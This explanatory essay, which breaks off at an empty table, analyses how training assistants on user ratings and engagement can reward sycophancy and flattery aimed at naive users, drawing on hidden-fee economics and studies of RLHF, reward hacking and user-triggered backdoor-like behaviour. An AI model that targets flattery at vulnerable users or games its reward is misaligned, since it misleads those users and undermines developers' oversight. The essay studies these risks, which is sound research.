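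Those heart rates are invented, but in Meta's experiment, pooling users' feedback did distort the model's behavior. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one when they end a conversation. As Han and colleagues raised the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2% and then 2.8%. The version trained most heavily on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, even though helpfulness still had more than twice the weight of hearts. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These results don't show that the people leaving hearts were naive, since many may have just enjoyed the warmer tone.

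Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe another kind of selection, which arises because users rate answers to their own prompts. The people who rate one kind of answer may therefore differ from those who rate another. In their example, medical experts ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained without information about who is asking can wrongly predict that all users like such answers.

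The same mistake can make flattery look more popular than it is. In the restaurant example, encouragement would earn 31% approval if everyone received it. But suppose that in past conversations it went mostly to people who had invited it, and nine in ten of those were naive. Its recorded approval would be 75%, compared with 79% for the warning. A developer comparing these figures would conclude that switching from the warning to encouragement lowers approval by about four points, when it would actually lower it by 48.

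People who rate answers to their own prompts may also favor agreement because they believe the mistake in the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, but doesn't test this. The figures for Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, fit the conjecture.

Users can also exaggerate. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that people using online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the result toward their own view. Someone who thinks two answers deserve four stars and three can give them five and one, which quadruples that person's *G* or *L*. A fixed scale limits how far this can go.

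### Time, spending and heavy users

If approval runs from 0 to 1, *G* can't exceed 1. With 2% naive users, exploitation then raises the average only if each sophisticated user's approval falls by less than about 0.02. Measures such as time spent or money paid have no comparable ceiling. A user who normally spends ten minutes a day with an assistant can cut back by at most ten minutes but can add hours.

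Suppose 100 people each use an assistant for ten minutes a day. A new version annoys 98 of them, who cut back to eight minutes, and absorbs the other two, who now stay for two hours. Total use rises from 1,000 minutes to 1,024, so the average rises even though 98 people use the assistant less. This happens whenever the absorbed group makes up more than 2/(110 + 2), or 1.8%, of users. The threshold can be even lower for spending. If the sophisticated users of a free service pay nothing under either version, their *L* in money is zero, and one naive user who pays more is enough to raise the average.

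Meta uses both kinds of measure for the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users talk to invented characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company refined these models over 15 versions and tested new ones on randomly chosen users for a week at a time. "Engagement breadth" is the average of a yes-or-no record of whether each user was active in each period. "Engagement depth" is total activity divided by the number of users who were active at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

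A heavy user can add at most one "yes" per period to breadth but any amount to depth. In the example of the 100 people, breadth would not change and depth would rise by 2.4%. One of Meta's versions raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. These averages don't show whether most users chatted somewhat more or a few chatted far more.

Depth also leaves out people who stop using the assistant. Suppose 49 of the 98 sophisticated users leave, the other 49 stay at ten minutes, and the two naive users go from ten minutes to twenty. Total use falls from 1,000 minutes to 530, yet depth rises from 10 minutes to 10.4. Breadth would fall by almost half, so it is better to report both measures, as Meta does.

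Meta used these measures to judge new versions, not as the reward in training. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, because Nie and colleagues found user signals too noisy. They also built models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-down, but used only the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would reply within ten minutes to select training examples. Both are yes-or-no signals, so no single reply can count for more than one.

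Heavy users can still dominate a yes-or-no signal if it is averaged over messages instead of people. Han and colleagues calculated the rate of hearts per prompt in their live test, so someone who sent fifty prompts counted fifty times as much as someone who sent one. This has the same effect as a higher *R*. If naive users make up 2% of the population but each send 41 times as many rated messages as other users, they supply about 45% of the ratings, which is enough for full encouragement to raise the average rating in the restaurant example.

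## What changes when the system can tell who is naive

When 2% of users are naive and everyone gets the same answer, the restaurant assistant earns the most approval by warning people. Suppose it can instead vary its answer with a cue, meaning anything in the prompt, the history or a stored profile that is more common among naive users than among others. One such cue might be a user's remark that they always follow the assistant's advice. A targeted policy gives exploitative answers only where such cues suggest a naive user. The sophisticated majority rarely sees those answers, so it rarely votes them down.

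### The condition for targeting

Let *p* be the probability that a user is naive, given that the cue is present. If the assistant switches from warning to encouragement in those conversations only, it gains *G* from a share *p* of them and loses *L* from the rest. The switch pays if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

With *G* = 0.6 and *L* = 0.5, *p* has to exceed 45%. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies only to users who show the cue.

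Take 10,000 users, of whom 200 are naive, and a cue that appears in 90% of conversations with naive users and 1% of the others. It picks out 180 naive users and 98 sophisticated ones, so *p* is 180/278, or about 65%, and exploitation pays. Average approval changes by

0.018 × 0.6 − 0.0098 × 0.5 = +0.006.

This small rise comes from a large change among the few naive users, whose approval goes from 20% to 74%, while approval among sophisticated users slips from 80% to 79.5%. A developer who compared the two versions on a million ratings each would see a slight but reliable improvement. More than a third of the people who receive the bad advice are sophisticated users whom the cue has misclassified, but there are too few of them to outweigh the gain among naive users.

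A cue that appears in 50% of conversations with naive users and 5% of those with sophisticated users picks out 100 naive users and 490 sophisticated ones. That makes *p* only 17%. Encouraging everyone who shows the cue would lower average approval by almost 0.02, so the policy gets higher approval by ignoring it.

In general, if the cue appears in a share *h* of naive conversations and a share *f* of the others, exploitation pays when

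*h*/*f* > (1 − α)*L* / (α*G*).

| Share of users who are naive | How many times as common the cue must be among naive users |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 |
| 2% | 41 |
| 1% | 83 |
| 0.1% | 830 |

The assistant needs stronger cues to identify members of a rarer minority, so a very small group keeps some protection as long as the assistant can't recognize its members reliably. But several weak cues can combine into strong evidence. If three cues are each four times as common among naive users as among others, and they occur independently within each group, all three will appear together 64 times as often among naive users. Real cues overlap, so multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence, but a long history contains many more than three cues.

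If a cue identified naive users perfectly, *p* would be 1, and exploiting them would raise average approval for any positive *G*, however small the minority and however much everyone else would hate the answer.

### A bank that learns who makes mistakes

Economists use the term naivete-based discrimination for a firm treating customers differently based on information about how naive they are. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) illustrates this with a monopoly bank. The bank charges a maintenance fee for an account and a fee of *a* for each dollar of overdraft, and it provides both services at no cost. Every customer values an account without overdrafts at $3. A sophisticated customer finds overdrafts convenient and uses 2 − *a* dollars of them. A naive customer expects to do the same but mistakenly overdraws another $2, perhaps by mistiming a bill.

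Since both types expect the same usage, both will pay the same maintenance fee, and the bank sets it at the most they will accept. Its average profit per customer is then

5 − *a*²/2 + 2α*a*.

The term 2α*a* is what the bank collects on mistaken overdrafts. The term *a*²/2 is the value that disappears because a higher fee puts customers off useful overdrafts. They foresee this, so the bank has to make up for it with a lower maintenance fee. Profit is highest at

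*a* = 2α.

A sophisticated customer is as well off as they would be without an account. A naive customer pays 2*a* in unexpected fees and ends up with a utility of −4α.

If 2% of customers are naive, the overdraft fee is 4 cents on the dollar and each naive customer loses 8 cents. Once the bank can identify them, it treats them as a separate group in which everyone is naive (α = 1). Their overdraft fee rises to $2 and their utility falls to −4, a fiftyfold increase in their loss. Sophisticated customers now pay no overdraft fee, but a higher maintenance fee cancels the benefit. Naive customers lose two dollars for every extra dollar the bank earns, because the higher fee also stops them from making overdrafts they valued.

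As with the hidden prices described earlier, competition leaves the overdraft fee unchanged and returns the profit to customers through a lower maintenance fee. When fully competitive banks learn who is naive, they still earn no profit, but every customer is worse off because sophisticated customers lose their small cross-subsidy and naive customers pay much higher overdraft fees.

The model of flattery in small doses has the same structure. With one policy for all users, the best strength of flattery was α*k*/*c*, or 0.022 when 2% of users are naive. With a cue, it becomes *pk*/*c*, calculated separately for users who show the cue and users who don't. If the cue appears in 90% of naive conversations and 1% of the others, the best strength is 0.71 where the cue is present and 0.002 where it is absent. The average over all users is still 0.022, so a developer who tracked only that average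 would see no change. But the average naive user now receives about 29 times as much flattery as before, and the average sophisticated user less than half as much.

### When customers differ in what they want

Heidhues and Kőszegi find a very different outcome when they keep the same demand for overdrafts but assume that heavy users overdraw because they value the convenience. A bank that recognizes these customers drops their overdraft fee to zero and charges them $11 for the account, which they will pay because they know what free overdrafts are worth to them. It also drops the overdraft fee for light users and charges them $5 for the account. Nobody avoids a useful overdraft, and the total value to the bank and its customers is as high as it can be.

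Without rivals, the bank keeps that value, and heavy users may lose a bargain they had when it couldn't tell them from light users. But some customers can gain. If most customers are heavy users, a bank that can't distinguish the two groups charges everyone $11, and light users go without an account. With information, it can serve both groups. If the information is imperfect, the bank mistakes some heavy users for light ones and charges them several dollars less than the account is worth to them.

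So a firm that sees only that some customers overdraw more cannot infer whether recognizing them will help or harm. A developer who sees only ratings faces the same problem, as in the Pell Grant and restaurant examples. (A later section covers a formal result in which personalization benefits users who reason correctly.)

### Who bears the cost of exploitation

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, naivete-based discrimination never makes everyone better off, but it can raise or lower total welfare, defined as firms' profits plus customers' utility. A hidden fee that only moves money from a customer to a firm leaves this total unchanged. The change in total welfare depends on the waste that comes with the fee, which they call a distortion, and on whose purchases it affects.

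Sometimes exploitation makes the product worse or costlier for every customer, which is called a homogeneous distortion. The casino that serves free alcohol and the bank above are examples. In the earlier example of a firm that changes its product to collect a hidden price *a*, the cost was *a*²/40 per customer. With 10% naive customers, the firm chose a hidden price of $2 and wasted 10 cents on each customer. If it can identify the naive customers, it charges them $20 and wastes $10 on each, but wastes nothing on the rest. The average waste rises from 10 cents to $1, because the extra $9.90 wasted on each naive customer exceeds the 10 cents saved on each of the nine others.

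Discrimination lowers total welfare in this way whenever *k*′(*a*)/*k*″(*a*) rises with *a*, where *k*(*a*) is the cost of the distortion. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider this a weak condition, and in their lending model it follows from a standard assumption about why people save. But they know of no market where anyone has measured it.

The result reverses when only sophisticated customers bear the waste, like the hotel guests who go out to find a café. A hotel that recognizes these guests has no reason to charge them for overpriced extras, so they no longer need to make an effort to avoid the charges. Perfect discrimination then maximizes total welfare. With strong competition, it can even help naive guests. When 10% of guests were naive and every guest paid the same room price, each naive guest paid $118 in total. If hotels compete for naive guests as a separate group, the room price for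 them falls to $80 and their total to $100. The total for sophisticated guests rises from $99, counting their effort, to $100.

Other waste arises only with naive customers. A car dealer may sell useless rustproofing that costs money to apply and that sophisticated buyers decline. The dealer loses nothing by offering it to those buyers, so it makes the offer to everyone, and learning who is naive does not change total welfare.

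An assistant can resemble any of these cases. If sophisticated users don't notice or mind an exploit, its *L* is zero, so a pooled policy already uses it and a cue changes nothing. If half the restaurant users were naive and the pooled policy had to be either a full warning or full encouragement, it would encourage everyone. A perfect cue would then restore the warning for the sophisticated half and leave the naive half no worse off. If only 2% were naive, the pooled policy would warn everyone, and a cue would harm the naive users by removing their warning without helping anyone else.

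The hotel's good outcome does not carry over to them, because the assistant collects no income from naive users that competition could return.

### Learning naivete from usage

Heidhues and Kőszegi point out in *Behavioral Industrial Organization* that naive customers who have the same expectations and preferences as sophisticated ones choose from any menu of contracts in the same way. A firm therefore can't identify them by offering a menu and needs other information, which is often easy to get. Their 2017 paper cites research in which two hypothetical questions from a household survey were enough to predict who buys the most overpriced loans.

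The best source of information about who is naive may be customers' past behavior. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen 2019) models firms that sell identical products over two periods. In the first period, they know nothing about individual customers. Each firm then sees which of its customers paid the hidden fee, so in the second period it knows which of them are naive, but its rivals do not.

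This gives the firm a profit that competition would otherwise remove. Let *c* be the cost of serving a customer and *ā* the highest possible hidden fee. A rival that wants to win the firm's naive customers has to offer a low visible price, but sophisticated customers will take that offer too and won't pay the fee. The rival loses money on any price below *c* − α*ā*. The informed firm can therefore keep its naive customers by offering them that price, while charging sophisticated customers *c*. It earns (1 − α)*ā* on each naive customer and nothing on the others, an average of

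α(1 − α)*ā*.

With a hidden fee of $20, the profit per customer is $1.80 when 10% are naive, $5 when half are, and $1.80 when 90% are. Profit is highest with a mix of customers because the sophisticated ones make it risky for rivals to poach. If most customers are naive, educating some of them about hidden fees can therefore raise a firm's profit. When all firms have the same usage data, rivals can aim offers at naive customers alone, and the profit disappears.

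Johnen assumes that customers do not infer from their offers that the firm considers them naive. To show how much such data can be worth, he cites the 2015 bankruptcy of Caesars Entertainment, in which creditors valued the casino company's customer loyalty program at $1 billion, more than any of its other assets.

An assistant can learn who is naive from usage in much the same way, using ratings instead of the hidden fee. In the restaurant example, naive users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 80% of the time and sophisticated users 30% of the time. A naive user is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as a sophisticated one to give one thumbs-up, and about 51 times as likely to give four in a row, which is above the threshold of 41.

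The assistant can learn who is naive without flattering anyone. Naive users reject the warning 80% of the time and sophisticated users 20% of the time, so a naive user is four times as likely to give a warning a thumbs-down and 64 times as likely to give three in a row. An assistant that has always given honest advice can therefore gather enough evidence that a user is naive to expect more approval from dishonest advice, as long as it can see how the user reacted.

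This calculation assumes that users rate every answer and that someone who was naive three times will be naive again. Most people rate few answers, although an angry reply or an abandoned conversation provides similar information. Someone who has wanted reassurance about investments may also react differently to medical advice.

In Johnen's model, a firm learns about its existing customers. Training adjusts one policy using the reactions of many users, so patterns found in some users can also shape responses to new ones. For example, if users who argued with warnings tended to reward encouragement, the policy can encourage a new user who argues with a warning.

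### What an assistant can use as a cue

The prompt alone contains cues about who is naive. Its topic may be enough, since an assistant can be honest about medicine and flattering about family quarrels without knowing anything about the person asking.

In 2017 Heidhues and Kőszegi suggested that the complexity of the words in someone's emails might also reveal naivete, and noted that Google let advertisers condition offers on such information. Language models can look for subtler signs. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) includes instructions for inferring a writer's psychology from a text, with categories such as hedging or certainty, trust or skepticism, whether the person seeks verification, and whether they ask for help or rely on themselves. Several of these could plausibly help distinguish people who check an answer from people who accept it.

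Some models already respond to wording of this kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invite unwarranted agreement and varied how open the writer seemed to being contradicted. Across 14 models, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the writer seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% at a medium level and 14.0% when the writer seemed open. In the human choices they analyzed, the preference for validating answers was also stronger where the user seemed less open. A targeted policy needs a cue that is visible in the text and goes with a greater reward for agreement. A closed manner meets both conditions, although it is not the same as naivety.

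A longer history lets a model infer things that the current message doesn't reveal. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave models these histories, or memory profiles drawn from them, and asked them to explain political topics. Participants judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. On a four-point scale, the explanations leaned about a quarter to half a point further toward a participant's views, but only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

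The researchers also tested personal advice, using a language model to judge whether each answer admitted any wrongdoing by the user. Memory profiles raised overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Full conversations made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable but didn't significantly change GPT 5.1.

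Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the writer directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message. The effect shrank when a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding separated the profile from the message. Conversations full of personal detail also raised agreement somewhat, even when they came from a different invented user. This suggests that part of the effect comes from a more personal setting rather than from knowledge of the individual.

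Both studies measured whether a model agrees more when it knows something about a person. They didn't test whether it agrees most with people who will be misled and approve of the answer, so neither shows that models single out naive users. They do show that user profiles and histories can change how honest an answer is, an effect that training could strengthen.

Deployed assistants now store a lot of this information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) covers 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. 84% of the entries were directly based on what the user had written.

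OpenAI has since extended the feature with a memory system called "Dreaming", which updates what it stores over time (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). In June 2026 OpenAI began to offer the new version to paying users in the United States, with free users to follow. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the profile includes things the user never typed, and that OpenAI concedes users can't see all of it. Users therefore can't fully check which cues about them the assistant holds.

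Memory also gives assistants new ways to be sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions about plausible but false memories. An assistant that goes along with a false memory confirms something its records don't contain.

A stored profile matters for training only if it is part of the input. When a developer trains the policy directly on users' ratings, only the policy needs the profile as input, because the ratings already differ between users. When the developer uses a separate reward model, that model also needs the profile or some other information about who is asking. Otherwise it predicts the same approval for everyone who sends the same prompt, and the policy gets no extra reward for treating them differently.

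In simulated training, Williams and colleagues produced models that used such cues. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular input triggers. They warn that users could create one unintentionally if their feedback teaches a model to behave harmfully only when given their profile. In their view, a separate model for each user would make this worse because training could then fit each person's weaknesses more closely.

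## How training discovers an exploit that nobody designed

A policy that encourages only the users who show a telling cue may earn more approval, but training still has to find it. A firm that wants a new hidden fee can hire people to invent one, but training can reinforce an exploitative answer only after the model happens to write one and somebody rewards it.

### What a new exploit is worth to a firm

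Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016), in *Exploitative Innovation*, calculate what a firm would pay for a way to raise its hidden price. Suppose a product costs $100 to supply and every firm collects a hidden price of $50, so competition has pushed the visible price down to $50. One firm then finds a way to raise its hidden price to $70, and its rivals can copy enough of the idea to raise theirs to $60. The rivals cut their visible price to $40. The inventor charges slightly less than $40, wins the whole market and takes in almost $110 per customer, a profit of nearly $10. If the rivals could copy everything, the inventor would make no profit. Printer makers have accordingly patented cartridge designs that don't benefit customers but help keep other companies' cartridges out.

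When the visible price is stuck at a floor, as it is for many bank accounts, a new fee is profitable even if every rival copies it, as described earlier. The bank that invents the fee may even want rivals to copy it. Suppose customers value an account at $30 more than it costs to run, and four banks of equal size each make $80 per customer by hiding fees. A bank that exposes the fees can earn up to $30 on every customer in the market, which is more than $80 on a quarter of them. If a new fee raises the profit from hiding to $130 per customer, keeping a quarter of the market earns more than exposing the fees, so all four banks keep hiding them. Heidhues and colleagues show that the inventor's entire profit then depends on the new fee, because without it a bank would have exposed the hidden fees.

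The developer of an assistant doesn't need an incentive to look for exploits. It already generates and scores answers to make the assistant more helpful, and this process can find an exploit at no extra cost. A bank wouldn't spend much to develop a fee that only a handful of customers would overlook. Training doesn't have to recover a development cost for each exploit, but it is limited by how often the exploit turns up in the data.

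### The first few samples

The process starts when the model writes an exploitative answer, which can happen because it samples its words partly at random. A naive user has to receive that answer and rate it highly. The reward model then has to learn to associate approval with the answer combined with a cue that the user is naive, since other users rate the same answer poorly. Finally, an update makes such answers more likely when the cue appears.

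Let *q* be the chance that the model writes the exploitative answer. The expected number of useful samples is

conversations × share rated × α × *q*.

If users rate 2% of conversations, 2% of users are naive and *q* is 0.1%, a million conversations yield 0.4 useful samples and a hundred million yield 40. These totals include only conversations in which the exploit could arise. A question about pasta, for example, doesn't help the model learn to flatter people about restaurants.

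Forty samples from naive users may be enough for a reward model to detect the pattern. Suppose again that the cue appears in 90% of conversations with naive users and 1% of the others. When users show the cue and get an encouraging answer, about 36 of the ratings come from naive users and 20 from sophisticated ones. With the approval rates from the restaurant example, 62% of these answers get a thumbs-up, compared with 41% of the warnings given to similar users. That gap is about three times as large as a typical chance difference, so a reward model could probably detect it if this were the only cue. But among thousands of possible cues, some will show a gap this large by chance.

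Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, so it starts with some relevant knowledge. If it has learned that anxious users like reassurance about their health, it may predict that anxious users with a business plan will like reassurance too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) also suggests that a little feedback can have a large effect, since a small volume of malicious ratings from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers. But attackers can concentrate their ratings on one target, while naive users spread theirs over many topics.

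The sophisticated majority has a large influence at this stage. In the same hundred million conversations, they rate about 1,960 encouraging answers and reject 70% of them. Until the reward model learns the cue, it will therefore predict that encouragement is unpopular, and updating on that prediction lowers *q* for everyone. If *q* falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, another hundred million conversations yield only 0.4 useful samples.

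Other changes can raise *q* before any naive user has rewarded the exploit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how traits spread. One simulation rewarded answer quality and varied how strongly a separate trait correlated with quality. The trait's frequency changed differently depending on that correlation, although the reward stayed the same. An assistant could pick up an exploit in this way. If users like a warm tone, and the model's warm answers also tend to leave out bad news, rewarding warmth will make the omissions more common.

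The model also does not have to produce the full exploit at the start. Williams and colleagues began with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all their scenarios, and relied on random sampling alone to find answers with higher ratings. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. They suggest that their training method is good at picking out small changes to harmless answers that raise the reward. For example, a warning with one reassuring sentence is presumably much more common than outright encouragement. Once such warnings are the norm, the model is more likely to produce one with two reassuring sentences.

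### How training reweights the answers

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, works out what training does once the reward is in place. If π₀(*y*) is the chance that the starting policy gives answer *y*, the best policy under the usual objective gives it with probability

π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

Here β is again the weight on staying close to the starting policy, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this weight, so its formula contains exp(β*r*).) So training raises or lowers the chance of answers the model could already give. If an exploitative answer earns Δ more reward than the alternative, training multiplies its odds by exp(Δ/β).

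In the restaurant example, users who show the cue described above give encouragement 0.21 more approval than a warning. In the table, approval is the reward and the initial chance of encouragement is 0.1%.

| Weight on staying close (β) | Factor by which the odds grow | Chance of encouragement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 70 | 6.5% |
| 0.03 | 1,200 | 54% |
| 0.02 | 41,000 | 98% |

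Among users without the cue, encouragement scores 0.50 lower than a warning. At β = 0.05, training reduces the chance that the assistant encourages these users to about one in twenty million. The same objective therefore makes the assistant more candid with them while making it more flattering to users with the cue.

The paper's first theorem covers any behavior. Let *g* measure how strongly an answer shows the behavior. Training changes the average of *g* by

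Cov(*g*, exp(*r*/β)) / *Z*,

where the covariance is taken over the answers that the starting policy would give. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so the behavior spreads if the answers that show it tend to carry larger weights. For a behavior that is either present or absent, with starting chance *p*, the change becomes

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *m*₁ is the average weight of answers that show the behavior and *m*₀ is the average weight of the rest.

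The factor *p*(1 − *p*), which also appeared in the earlier formula for gentle training, is close to zero when a model is sure of its answer. A model may be sure, for example, when a user guesses that muscle can turn into fat, as in one of the paper's test questions. Training has more room to change the response to a risky restaurant plan, because a model may lean either way. But low variation protects people only while training is gentle. In the table, a starting chance of 0.1% rises to 0.3% or 98%, depending on β.

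Strong training can also reverse the direction of the change. Gentle training responds to the average reward of each kind of answer, whereas strong training gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose honest answers always score 1, while flattering answers score 5 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. Flattery averages only 0.25, and gentler training (β = 2) makes it rarer. Under stronger training (β = 1), the few high-scoring flattering answers outweigh the rest, and flattery spreads. A developer who sees no problem after light training therefore can't assume that more of the same training is safe.

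Developers can also use a reward model without updating the policy, by sampling several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method. If an exploitative answer comes up once in a thousand samples and always scores highest, the user sees it 6% of the time with 64 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures responsible, which could help developers address the cause of a bad trait.

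### From raters' bias to a reward for agreement

The theorems above start from a given reward. When the reward is learned from people's comparisons of answers, only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction directly show whether people prefer agreement to correction, so Shapira and colleagues look at those pairs. If *P* is the probability that the agreeing answer wins, its log-odds are ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), and they average these over all such pairs. When people's choices fit the formula assumed in the reward model, this average equals the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction. Gentle training then increases agreement if the average is positive.

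The average log-odds can be negative even if agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09 because a few strong objections outweigh many mild preferences. The reward model therefore scores agreement lower than correction.

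A population that mixes naive and sophisticated users often won't fit the reward model's formula exactly. The paper proves that agreement still gets the higher reward if the average log-odds are large compared with the misfit. Otherwise, correction can get the higher reward even when the average log-odds favor agreement. In one constructed example with four answers, the average is +0.32, but the fitted reward is 0.07 higher for correction.

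The relevant bias is toward whatever the user believes. Raters may favor agreement with a user who supports a policy and also with one who opposes it, so the reward model can still learn to reward agreement in general, even if the data includes both sides of every issue.

Shapira and colleagues used three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The share of prompts on which agreement scored higher, roughly 30–40%, was similar at all three sizes. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested an answer.

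As described earlier, the gap in scores predicted whether picking the highest-scoring answers would make sycophancy more or less common, even though the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model. A version of the tested model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point. However, the researchers produced the two kinds of answer by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the reward models may have been responding partly to the more encouraging tone of the supportive answers.

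### Why a rare cue gives little protection

The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately and doesn't include the share of prompts that contain the cue. At β = 0.03, the chance of encouragement in conversations with the cue ends up at 54% whether one user in a hundred shows it or one in a million, as long as the cue identifies naive users equally well. Rarity only makes the reward slower to learn. If a tenth as many users are naive, the developer needs ten times as many conversations to collect 40 useful samples. Under a pooled policy, by contrast, a tenth as many naive users means a tenth as much flattery.

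This result assumes unlimited feedback and perfect optimization. In a real training run, the policy also changes slowly when the answer itself is rare. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a policy with a few possible answers. Each update to an answer is proportional to its current probability and to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. If the policy has only two possible answers, starting one at 0.1% instead of 1% makes its probability take about ten times as long to double.

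In one of these simulations, a model can either do a task properly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always works. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to do the task properly and may appear to have settled there, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. When each update uses only a few samples, early luck can also lead otherwise identical runs to different solutions. Geodesic presents these simulations as aids to intuition and doesn't claim that language models behave the same way. If they do, a developer could test an assistant before further training teaches it an exploit.

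### When discovery fails

Training can't find an exploit that the model never produces. In the simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait could not spread if none of the available answers showed it, even when it was correlated with reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) questioned whether reinforcement learning as then practiced was discovering new behavior rather than mostly sharpening what a model could already do. Sharpening is enough to reinforce flattery or false reports of success, since models can already write both. An unfamiliar scheme that takes many steps would be harder to find by chance.

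In four games described in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit built-in flaws without being told to. One of the games involved complying differently depending on the context. Poor exploration can also favor the exploit over the honest answer. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), capable models settled on a strategy that earned good rewards before they had discovered the safe one.

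Discovery also fails when too few naive users leave ratings. Under the earlier assumptions, a service with a million relevant conversations would collect 0.4 useful samples on average, and fewer if naive users rate less often than others. Collecting feedback for longer or pooling it across similar products raises the number. But more ratings won't produce a targeted policy if neither the reward model nor the policy can detect the cue.

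A strong penalty on departing from the starting policy can keep an exploit rare even when the reward model has already learned to favor it. At β = 0.2, encouragement rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%. But *LLM Hypnosis* notes that developers often retrain models on new batches of user feedback. If each round penalizes distance from the previous round's model, the effects multiply. At β = 0.05, encouragement would rise from 0.1% to 6.5% in the first round and to 83% in the second. A strong penalty also limits useful changes, so Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty on agreement, which a later section covers.

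The last obstacle is spillover. The same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so training can't change its behavior toward one group in complete isolation. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one scenario often carried over to others. If encouragement spreads to sophisticated users, they give it lower ratings. In the restaurant example, fewer than 3% of users show the cue, and switching to encouragement raises their approval by less than half as much as it lowers everyone else's. So average approval falls if the rate of encouragement for other users rises by more than about an eightieth of its rise for users with the cue. A model that can't separate the groups this well earns more approval by warning everyone. But bad ratings from users without the cue can also train a capable model to tell the groups apart.

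## Experiments that trained models on exploitable feedback

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user ratings teaches a model to recognize and exploit a small group of naive users. They simulated all the users, so their results show how training on exploitable feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give such feedback.

### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated every reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They chose the feedback this way because the second model was bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally.

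They updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad and so suits thumbs ratings. KTO compares each reply's probability under the current policy with its probability under a reference copy of the model. If *r* is the logarithm of that ratio, training adjusts the policy to increase

σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for a thumbs-up and σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for a thumbs-down.

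Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), *z* measures how far the policy has moved from the copy on average, and β was 0.1. Training makes approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, training has little further effect on a reply whose probability has already changed a lot.

After each update, the new policy held new conversations, and training continued until the average rating stopped rising. Training used no separate reward model, so the policy could use anything in the conversation directly as a cue. The choice of KTO probably matters little, because a simpler method that only imitates the highest-rated conversations gave similar results, although it learned more slowly and less reliably.

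### What the model learned in each setting

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations for 28 scenarios across four settings. In the first experiments, every simulated user was naive.

| Setting | Scenarios | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
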